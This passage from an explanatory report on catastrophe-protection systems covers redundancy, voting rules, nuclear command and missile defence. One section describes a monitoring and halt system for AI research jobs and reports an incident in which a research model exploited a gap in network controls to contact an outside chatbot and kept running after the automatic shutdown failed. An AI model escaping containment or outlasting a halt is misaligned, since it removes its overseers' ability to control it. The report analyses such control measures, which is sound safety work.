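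Confirmation that doesn't rely on a language model, such as growing the organism in a laboratory, is a better check. It has its own faults, but there is much less reason to expect it to fail on the same cases as an AI.

### When an extra layer makes things worse

Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that an extra layer of protection can reduce safety, not just fail to improve it. He was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where the obvious response to the attacks of September 2001 was to hire more. Each extra guard makes an attack from outside harder but is also another person who might help the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance that a force includes at least one such person is about 1% with 10 guards and about 10% with 100.

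Sagan described three ways redundancy backfires. One is that the added part can interact with the rest of the system in hidden ways, the problem Perrow had stressed. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates below the core late in construction to make a meltdown less dangerous. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

People may also neglect a duty they share with others. In April 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot had identified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement. The crew of a radar aircraft was also watching the area and did not intervene.

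If one reviewer working alone misses 5% of errors, two equally careful and independent reviewers together miss 0.25%. But if each relies on the other and misses 30%, together they miss 9%. In this example, two reviewers do worse than one once each misses more than about 22%.

Finally, a backup can encourage people to take greater risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers at the company that made the boosters argued that if the main seal failed, a second would hold. The cold affected both seals, hot gas escaped, and all seven astronauts died. A global protective system could have the same effect on a larger scale. For example, laboratories might begin riskier experiments because they expect the detection network to catch any leak.

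Sagan argues from cases, which show that these problems happen but not how often. Airliners are plainly safer with a second engine, and hospitals are plainly safer with emergency generators. These backups are tested regularly, and everyone knows who is responsible for maintaining them. The same conditions would help in a protective system, as would asking reviewers to record their judgments before they see anyone else's.

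### Voting rules

A system with several channels also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. A rule that reduces missed threats increases false actions, and vice versa. Suppose each channel wrongly calls for action in one reading per 1,000 and misses 1% of real threats. The table shows the results both when errors are independent and when 5% of each kind of error is common to all the channels.

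| Act if | False actions per million readings, independent | Threats missed, independent | False actions per million readings, 5% shared | Threats missed, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only channel says so | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| either of two says so | 2,000 | 0.01% | 1,950 | 0.06% |
| both of two say so | 1 | 1.99% | 51 | 1.94% |
| two of three say so | 3 | 0.03% | 53 | 0.08% |

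Engineers often require two out of three channels to agree before a system acts, because this rule greatly reduces both false actions and failures to act when the channels are independent. Shared errors undo much of the reduction in false actions, but the system still takes far fewer of them than it would with a single channel.

The rule can also change without anyone noticing. If one of the three channels sticks at "no threat", the system acts only when both of the others report a threat, and the share of events it misses rises to about 2%. If a channel sticks at "threat", either of the others can trigger the action alone, and false actions rise to about 2,000 per million. Operators therefore need to know about a broken channel even when the system's decisions look normal.

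Two channels may be enough where stopping is safe, because the system can switch to a harmless default state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned them red. The Airbus A310's flap controls, which pilots could land without, disconnected if their two programs disagreed. A missile defence has no such safe state, because failing to fire during an attack may be as bad as firing when there is no attack.

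One system can use different rules for different actions. In a pathogen network, a single positive result might be enough to order another sample, while closing an airport would take positive results from two different kinds of test. The network would then resample often but rarely close an airport. But these rules only count votes, and if the same AI has summarised the evidence for every voter, their agreement may be weak evidence.

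### Spreading protection out

All these arrangements still leave one system making one decision. A more thorough alternative is to have many protective systems under separate control, so that if one fails, the others keep working.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* develops this idea from Drexler's active shields. It argues that cheap technology may let a few people kill nearly everyone, but that a world government strong enough to stop them would be a single point of failure whose self-destruction could also destroy civilization. It proposes a "multipolar active shield", a network of automated monitors and enforcement machines in which no component is assumed to be trustworthy. Each component watches its neighbours as well as looking for dangerous activity elsewhere. If one goes rogue, the others shut it down together.

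The sensors would encrypt their data and release information only when it met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether a bag contains explosives. Anyone could inspect the rules. All the parties would test them in simulation and then switch the system on at the same time.

Nobody has built such a system, and its designers acknowledge several difficulties. Automated enforcement depends on sensors, some of which may belong to people who want to deceive the system. If a component secretly leaks private data, neighbouring components can't detect it. Whoever is ready first has a reason to deploy alone, and rivals who fear this have a reason to attack first. The Foresight Institute has ["no simple answer"] to that problem, and it admits to a "great fear" that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

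Another weakness of the design is that its components, though separately owned, all enforce the same rules. If those rules wrongly classify a harmless vaccine factory as a weapons plant, every honest component will act against it, and any that refuses may look like the rogue. The shield is a voting system, and an error in the shared rules affects every voter. Mutual suspicion therefore guards against a corrupt member much better than against a shared mistake. It also works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined, which has not always been true of the world's armed forces.

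Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a less forceful version in 2023, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, particularly those that work without a central authority to decide who is dangerous. Examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines, software with mathematical proofs of security and power supplies that keep working when the grid fails. Households, companies and cities can adopt these one at a time, without waiting for agreement on a world plan.

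In 2025 Buterin also discussed a chip that would let large AI computers run only if three international bodies each supplied a signature every week. The signatures would work for all such computers or for none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Under this voting rule, any one of the three bodies could stop everything. If each body failed to sign by accident in one week out of 1,000, the world's large AI computers would stop by mistake about once every six years. That risk is the tradeoff for being able to stop them reliably on purpose, and the design reintroduces a single point of failure, which d/acc otherwise tries to avoid.

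### What passive measures can do

The most practical distributed protection is passive, such as Maurer's ultraviolet lamps and reusable respirators, described earlier. One promising kind of lamp emits far-ultraviolet light at 222 nanometres, which damages microbes but penetrates skin and eyes much less than the light of older germicidal lamps. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that such lamps cut the number in the air by about 98%. The benefit may be smaller in real buildings, which have corners, furniture and people who stand close together. The lamps also produce some ozone, so ventilation still matters.

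Lamps and respirators, like the air filter described earlier, can't raise a false alarm, but respirators work only if people have them within reach and wear them properly.

Passive protection can also be useful when it has large gaps. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others on average, and lamps and respirators prevent 80% of transmission in the places that use them. If those places account for 60% of all transmission, each person infects 1.56 others. The epidemic still grows, but one case leads to about 85 new cases instead of 59,000 in the tenth round of infection. That gives people time to make a vaccine. The measures would have to cover about 83% of transmission to stop the growth.

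### Gaps, weak enforcement and shared suppliers

Gaps are much more serious when a single failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of 195 countries must prevent anyone from releasing a self-copying machine, and each has a 99.9% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of a release somewhere is still about 18% a year. Spreading responsibility does not help here, and a central authority might do better, if it worked.

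Detection is different because one success may be enough. If 20 countries each had only a 10% chance of noticing a new outbreak early, and their chances were independent, at least one would notice 88% of the time. But having more countries watching would also produce more false alarms. If each country raised one every 50 years, the 20 together would raise one every two and a half years, and other governments would need a way to check each alarm before acting.

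Participation in a distributed system is also hard to enforce. A city that cleans its indoor air also protects its visitors and neighbours, so it may spend less than would be best for everyone. A country that neglects its sewage monitoring saves money and can still hope that others will raise the alarm. Treaties and subsidies can help, but firm enforcement needs an organisation with power over the members, and an organisation powerful enough to provide it brings back the danger that distribution was meant to avoid.

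Even a system with many owners can have few suppliers. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, China made about half of the world's face masks. When demand rose everywhere in early 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of medical supplies, and hospitals that had arranged their purchases separately ran short at the same time. Similarly, in December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component for recording what a program does. Many companies, including direct competitors, had built Log4j into their products, and many customers did not know they had it.

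A worldwide pathogen network could easily develop the same weakness. One American company, Illumina, made most of the machines that sequenced DNA in the 2010s and early 2020s, and laboratories in many countries compare their results with the same public databases. If 20 national networks each missed half of all new outbreaks in the early stages, and their misses were independent, all 20 would miss about one outbreak in a million. If 5% of each network's misses came from a fault in a machine, database or AI model that all of them used, all 20 would miss about one in 40.

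Governments could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to list the components in their products and by keeping any one design below a certain share of the network. But using several designs leaves less experience with each. If 200 countries all ran one design for thirty years, they would gather 6,000 years of experience, which can rule out failure rates above 0.05% a year. Divided equally among four designs, the same total gives each 1,500 years, which can rule out only rates above 0.2%. In return, a fault in one design disables a quarter of the network instead of all of it. For detecting epidemics, that is probably a good trade, because the other three-quarters would soon notice the outbreak. But for a system that can't have a gap anywhere, losing any quarter is a complete failure, so a fault in any of the four designs would be enough to cause one.

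## Who or what decides to act, and how fast

Even in a system with many backups, a person or a program must decide how to respond to an alarm, and the threat limits how long that can take. A protective response requires detecting a threat, confirming it, deciding what to do and acting. If an attack does its damage after 30 minutes and the other steps take 15, the decision can take at most 15 minutes. This limit often determines whether a person can make the decision.

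### A missile attack and a pandemic

| Step | Missile attack on the United States | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites detect the launch almost at once | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 |
| Confirm | Radars may find the missiles after about 10 minutes | Scientists publish the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 |
| Decide | The president has at most about 15 minutes | WHO's emergency committee first meets on 22 January and agrees on 30 January |
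| Act | Sending the order and launching takes perhaps 5 minutes | Governments close borders, schools and businesses over the following weeks |

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the American process. Infrared satellites send their data to three command centres, where officers judge how likely an attack is and may bring the president into a conference within minutes. Radars then provide independent confirmation. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and no law requires the president to consult anyone first. Wellerstein (2020) finds that almost every nuclear-armed state gives this power to a single head of state.

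The 15 minutes are what remains of a missile flight of about 30 minutes. The president may spend much of that time moving to a bunker, waiting for advisers to connect and hearing the options. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 12 minutes, leaving only 7 minutes to detect the attack, confirm it and decide how to respond.

This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The president can instead wait for the impact and retaliate later, for example with submarines. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recommended giving up launch on warning and building a command system that could survive an attack. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the US Senate that paying for more decision time in a crisis was among the wisest uses of money. Feaver added that a reform could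 make war more likely if it gained time by making the weapons unusable.

A pandemic has no fixed deadline, but delay does more harm the longer it lasts. On 23 January, WHO's committee could not agree whether COVID-19 was an international emergency, and it took another week to decide that it was. If infections doubled every five days, a one-day debate would mean 15% more of them and a seven-day debate 2.6 times as many. People have enough time to decide, and the greater danger is that they take too long. Even a faster declaration might have changed little, because it did not oblige governments to do anything in particular and many waited for weeks afterwards.

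When an interceptor has to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, there is too little time for a useful human decision. If the engine burns for 180 seconds, tracking takes 45 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 120, then 15 seconds are left. An officer could press a button in that time but could not find out whether the alarm was real. Any useful human decision would have to come earlier, when someone chooses whether, where and for how long to let the software fire by itself.

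### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and never otherwise. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often undermine the other. If officers in the field can launch on their own authority, killing the country's leaders won't prevent retaliation, but a confused or disloyal officer could start a war.

Engineers build protections against accidental detonation into the weapon itself. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits this protection to three principles and simple mechanical parts. Isolation puts barriers between the detonator and any source of energy. Incompatibility means that the barriers open only in response to an unusual signal that a short circuit would not produce by chance. Inoperability means that in a fire, for instance, some essential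 part fails before the barriers do. Many weapons also have sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has moved as it would in a real flight.

Other measures guard against people using the weapons without authority. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps the warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. Under the two-person rule, no one may carry out a critical step alone, so the two officers of an American missile crew must operate separate switches together. Separate authorisation means the people with the weapons cannot produce a valid order themselves and must receive one from higher command and check its codes.

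A two-person crew that must agree before launching is much less likely than a single officer to launch without an order, but about twice as likely to fail to carry out a valid one. The same tradeoff applies to any system that acts only when both of its channels agree.

All these locks check where an order comes from, not whether the reasons for it are true, so a president deceived by a false alarm could send an order that passes every check. Some reformers want cabinet officials to certify certain launch orders, which would extend the two-person rule to the top of the chain of command. Certification would use some of the 15 minutes, and an unreachable official might block a justified order.

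Strict controls can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who find the rules unworkable invent ways around them that their superiors don't know about. A laboratory whose safety system keeps stopping legitimate work could expect its staff to do the same.

### Fail-safe, fail-deadly and Perimeter

A warhead is fail-safe if a fire disables it. A country may still want its nuclear force as a whole to be fail-deadly, so that it can retaliate even if its leaders are killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in English as the Dead Hand, for this purpose.

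Perimeter's existence is well established. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, identified this as a test of the system. According to later accounts, the first missile was a command rocket that, during its flight, broadcast a launch order to the second. The retired Russian general Viktor Yesin, quoted on the blog Russian Defense Policy, says that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

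Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. Blair wrote in 1993 that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system, says that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In Hoffman's account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the command rockets. Outsiders cannot check which description fits the present system.

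Perimeter's defenders argue that it made war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the launch conditions being hard to meet by mistake, and those conditions are not independent. One nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist, could set off the sensors and cut the link to the general staff at the same time. The officers in the bunker, if they existed, would then be the only safeguard. Retaliation was also less certain than it sounds because, as Yesin points out, only missiles that had survived the first strike could be launched.

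Feaver told the Senate that engineers had long been able to remove people from the launch sequence entirely, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought doing so foolhardy. People introduce risks, but they can also notice that something is wrong, as a Soviet officer did in the usual example.

### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The screen showed the launch of an American missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Relations with the United States were very bad after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

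Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm and later gave several reasons. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Colleagues watching the satellites' images could not see a rocket's flame, and ground radars found nothing in the minutes that followed. He also said he had not been certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

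The details come largely from what Petrov and a few retired officers said years later. Podvig (2025) calls documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". It is also unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack.

One correct judgement is weak evidence about what other officers would do. Even if only one officer in 20 would have doubted the alarm, there was a 5% chance that such an officer was on duty, so the case barely rules out a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding the four American false alarms described earlier, in 1960, 1979 and twice in June 1980, makes five correct judgements out of five. That record is still compatible with officers being wrong about 45% of the time. The sample is also biased, because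 if somebody had made the opposite choice and caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

Petrov did not think he was typical. He said he had trained as an engineer, and that the professional soldiers on his team would probably have reported an attack. His reasoning could also have failed in a different situation, because an officer who dismisses any warning of fewer than a hundred missiles will catch most false alarms but will also dismiss a small real attack.

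### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot missile batteries, which had let a Scud through in 1991 because of a clock error, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

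People were at the controls every time. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to recognise general types of threat, but not to identify false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information to check against the computer's output. The aircraft's own identification signal had probably failed.

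In the April case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a preparation, which seemed reversible. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, without a further order.

A 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which meant millions of encounters in which an error could occur. If the software misclassifies a friendly aircraft once in every 100,000 encounters, it makes ten mistakes in a million. Operators would let one of those ten through if they caught 90% of them, and nine if they caught 10%.

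Experiments suggest that people often miss a computer's errors. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to about 97% of the events that mattered. Students with one responded to about 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it. The study did not test soldiers, but soldiers under fire have less time to check other instruments.

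Leveson argues that so-called operator error usually comes from a design that made the error inevitable. The difference between Petrov and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado supports this. Petrov had several minutes, separate sensors and a technical understanding of how the satellites might fail. The Patriot crew had one minute and a screen that displayed the computer's conclusion. A person in a system like the Patriot's can approve the computer's conclusion but has little basis for judging it independently.

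### OpenAI's halt system

AI companies now face the same choice on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops them. Control Room tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

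凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a monitoring system that examines a model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, the system either raises an alert or automatically pauses the job by sending its number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The 35 seconds come from stored permissions that take time to expire. If Control Room breaks, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs that Control Room covers until Control Room is working again.

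In an incident two months earlier, most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network controls and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

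Detection and human acknowledgement together took 18 minutes, and acting took about 150 minutes. A working 35-second halt would have cut the whole response to under 19 minutes. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but in a case like this that would save only 3% of those 19 minutes, far less than faster detection would save.

Halting a training job by mistake costs little when only one company is affected. If a job uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a four-hour halt wastes $120,000. Training jobs regularly save their progress, so little else is lost. Longer stops cost more, but OpenAI has chosen to accept them. SecurityWeek reports that the company paused some training for two weeks during the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表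 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

How sure an operator should be before halting depends on these costs. Let P be the chance that an alarm is real, B the net harm that a halt prevents if it is, and C the harm that a halt does if it is not. Halting is worthwhile if

P > C / (B + C)

If C is $120,000 and a real escape would do $120 million of damage, the threshold is about 0.1%. The company should halt the job even if 99.8% of such alarms are false, and it has no reason to wait for a person.

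The answer changes if hospitals depend on the models. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use one model to check prescriptions, and halting it by mistake causes one extra death for every 100 hospitals, or 100 deaths in total. If halting it in response to a real alarm would save 100 lives on balance, the threshold for halting rises to 50%, and the system should no longer act on an alarm that is probably false.

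Power grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second. If they relied on a model to do this and halting it caused a blackout, the model could restart in seconds, but the grid might need hours or days to recover. The blackout may also do irreversible harm to people who depend on the grid.

The default state would need to change too. Refusing every request when Control Room breaks is safe as long as stopping a model harms nobody. A control system that worked 99.99% of the time would be down for about 53 minutes a year, which a research laboratory would hardly notice. If the same default applied to every hospital that used the model, each failure would cut them all off at once. OpenAI does not currently use Control Room this way, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have separate emergency measures. An international halt would need to solve the same problem,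 for example by giving hospitals a simpler local program to fall back on.

### Automating what can be undone

These cases suggest automating actions that are minor and reversible, and requiring slower human authorisation for all others. Software can order a second sewage sample, pause a research job or wake an official without human approval, but people should decide whether to close a country's airports or launch a missile. Automating the preparations can also leave people more of the available time to decide.

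It works well for pandemics, where drastic measures can wait a day or two for debate. It works less well for actions that seem harmless only to those who take them, because whether a step is reversible depends partly on who is watching. When American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980, they could switch them off again, but an enemy who saw dozens of bombers getting ready might have responded before the crews did so.

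An airport can recover much more easily from a two-hour closure than from a two-month one, so an automatic closure should expire unless a person renews it. The same rule would be dangerous for a halted AI model, because a model that was really escaping could continue when the halt expired. It would be better to keep the model stopped and require a person to review the halt within a set time.

The rule gives no good answer when an action is both irreversible and too urgent for a person to judge. Navies have accepted automation in one such case. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that dozens of countries have for years used fully autonomous guns as ships' last defence against missiles. A person decides when to switch the gun on, its range is short, and few friendly objects approach a ship at a missile's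 speed. A person could also switch on a planet-wide interceptor network, but the network would probably have to stay on all the time, and it would have neither of the other two limits.

Waiting can also be dangerous, since nobody can undo the infections that happen while officials authorise a quarantine. Governments can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what evidence will justify each measure and naming a deputy for every official who has to approve it.

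Finally, the automatic part must be unable to take the irreversible action. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the aircraft's software switched to a missile in a better position, which was live. The pilot had followed instructions exactly, and the software had worked as its designers intended. Leaving the live missiles on the ground would have made the mistake impossible.

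## Miscommunication between operators, the public and governments

Even a protective system that makes the right decision can do harm if other people misunderstand what it is doing. A message may fail to arrive or may be wrong. People who received no message may see an action and misjudge its purpose.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had written to countries in the region about launches planned for January and February. According to the Nuclear Museum, the notice never reached Russian officials or warning radar crews, most likely because of a bureaucratic error.

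Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance closely matched those of a Trident II, which American submarines carry, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) explains. Petrov had doubted his alarm in 1983 partly because five missiles were too few for a first strike. That reasoning was less reassuring here, because Russian planners thought an attack might begin with a single missile exploding high up to blind their radars. The alert reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal for authorising a strike. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

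A former CIA official called the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions that description, with good reason. Only one rocket was in the air, relations with Washington were fairly good, and nobody has shown that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

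The notice may also have arrived without anyone seeing why it mattered. More than 600 rockets had flown from Andøya before, but this one was much bigger than any of them. An official who assumed the letter described another routine launch would have missed the rocket's size, which the radar crews needed to know.

A notice that passes through several offices is easy to lose. If each of five offices forwards it 98% of the time, about one notice in ten never reaches the radar crew. Sending it by a second, independent route cuts that to about one in 100. Requiring the crew to acknowledge the notice may be better still, because the sender then knows when it hasn't arrived, and a research rocket launch can usually wait a day.

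### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, investigated and published its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor at the state's emergency agency starts a drill by playing a recorded warning over the phone |
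| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a real alert to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The military's Pacific Command confirms that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but sends nothing to people who already have it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:22 | The agency has reached all the major broadcasters |
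| About 8:30 | Staff consult the federal emergency agency about what kind of correction to send |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones |

The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but in between it said "This is not a drill." The AP (2018) reported that the officer who sent the alert took it as real, while colleagues in the same room understood that it was an exercise. The agency often ran this drill without warning its officers, to make it more realistic. According to Radio World, the night supervisor deliberately ran it that morning during the change of shift, when responding would be hardest. The day supervisor had misunderstood the plan, so nobody was properly supervising the officers who took the call.

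The software made the mistake easy. Officers chose test and live alerts from the same screen, and for either one they only had to confirm that they were sure they wanted to send it. An officer who believed a missile was coming would naturally confirm. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* notes that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm. Hawaii's own inquiry blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

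The slow correction was arguably the worse failure. The agency knew within about three minutes that the alert was false, but it had no correction ready and no procedure for sending one. If it had, it could have reached every phone by about 8:11. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so people who relied on their phones learned they were safe well after it would have landed.

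The agency later began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC also recommended that nobody use the phrase "this is not a drill" in a drill. A global protective system might send its warnings to billions of people in many languages, and a correction would have to reach the same people through the same channels.

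### A defence that looks like preparation for attack

Missile defence can cause trouble even when nobody sends a wrong message. Suppose country B has 300 nuclear warheads, and its rival, country A, builds a defence that can stop 30. If a surprise attack by A destroyed 90% of B's warheads, A's defence could stop the 30 that were left.

| | Warheads that reach A without a defence | Warheads that reach A with the defence |
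|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with all 300 | 300 | 270 |
| B retaliates after A's surprise attack | 30 | 0 |

The defence barely affects a full attack, but it stops the whole retaliation. A may have built it only to stop a few missiles from a smaller country. But B's planners see that A could now attack and escape retaliation, and they have to plan for what A can do, whatever A says it intends.

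B has several ways to restore its ability to retaliate. It could double its arsenal to 600 warheads, so that 60 survive and 30 get through. In this example, B would have to build ten more warheads for every extra one that A can stop. B could instead put more of its missiles on submarines or trucks, so that 20% survive instead of 10%, and 30 would get through without any new warheads. Or it could plan to launch all 300 as soon as its sensors report an attack. This is the cheapest option and the most dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war. In a crisis, B might strike first, since it would expect to lose most of its force by waiting.

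Uncertainty about how many warheads a defence can stop makes this worse. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. If American planners expect to fire four at each warhead, they count on stopping 11. A cautious rival might assume that every interceptor hits a different warhead and plan for 44. If only 10% of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike, it would need 330 more to cover the difference of 33. The United States might then see that build-up as evidence of hostile plans.

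Using missile defences could also cause a misunderstanding. Interceptors fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would fly towards Russia, and Russian radar crews would have only minutes to identify them.

Supporters of missile defence reply that even a limited defence makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker can't predict which targets will survive. A defence that protects the country's leaders also lets them wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once, and it might stop a single missile launched by accident. These benefits could reduce the pressure on A to launch early, but the same defence increases the pressure on B.

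Supporters also doubt that rivals respond to missile defence. The United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, yet it and Russia agreed in 2010 to cut their deployed warheads. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to American defences, though Russia might have wanted some of them anyway. This history suggests that a small defence doesn't always start an arms race, but it is weak evidence about how rivals would respond to a much larger defence.

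### Golden Dome and its rivals

President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly includes Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the director of the programme, Golden Dome, described a narrower priority of defending against rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association says this was the first public detail on how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out the order. The programme's first stage, due in 2028, would mainly connect existing equipment. The second, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

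Russia and China had objected long before that speech. In a joint statement of 8 May 2025 they called the programme "deeply destabilizing" and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month China's foreign ministry said the plan had a strongly offensive character and urged Washington to drop it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder and called the defence a sovereign matter for the United States. But in September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits of the last US-Russian nuclear treaty for a year after it expired in February 2026, and warned that putting interceptors in space could undo that offer.

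These governments have reasons to exaggerate, since objecting has no downside and might delay a rival's weapon. Their objections still follow from the arithmetic, especially for China, whose arsenal is much smaller than Russia's. Guetlein's narrower aim might reassure Beijing about the first stage, but it is less relevant to the second, and an interceptor built to stop one country's missile could be used against another's.

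The programme's secrecy makes reassurance harder. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon refused to brief even the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress. If American budget analysts can't see the design, Chinese planners have to guess at it, and they will probably overestimate what the system can do.

Space-based interceptors still have to pass a flight test. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that shows it can send one to a chosen point in space. The first large tests of the wider Golden Dome system checked its software and the connections between its sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November 2026 senators proposed an extra $9.4 billion for 2027 but objected to the way the Pentagon funds the programme, DefenseScoop reports. Rivals are therefore already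 reacting to a defence whose most worrying part, the interceptors, may never work or receive enough money.

### Notices, hotlines and shared data

A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 that includes advance notice of missile and space launches. China has not joined, but it warned the United States before a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Such notices help with tests and research flights, but nobody can announce a real interception a day ahead, so the operators of a protective system also need a way to explain its actions as they happen.

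A hotline can let one government explain its military movements to another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried text instead of speech, which gave both sides time to translate and think. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the USS *Liberty* only to help the ship after an attack, which Soviet forces could not have learned from seeing the aircraft.

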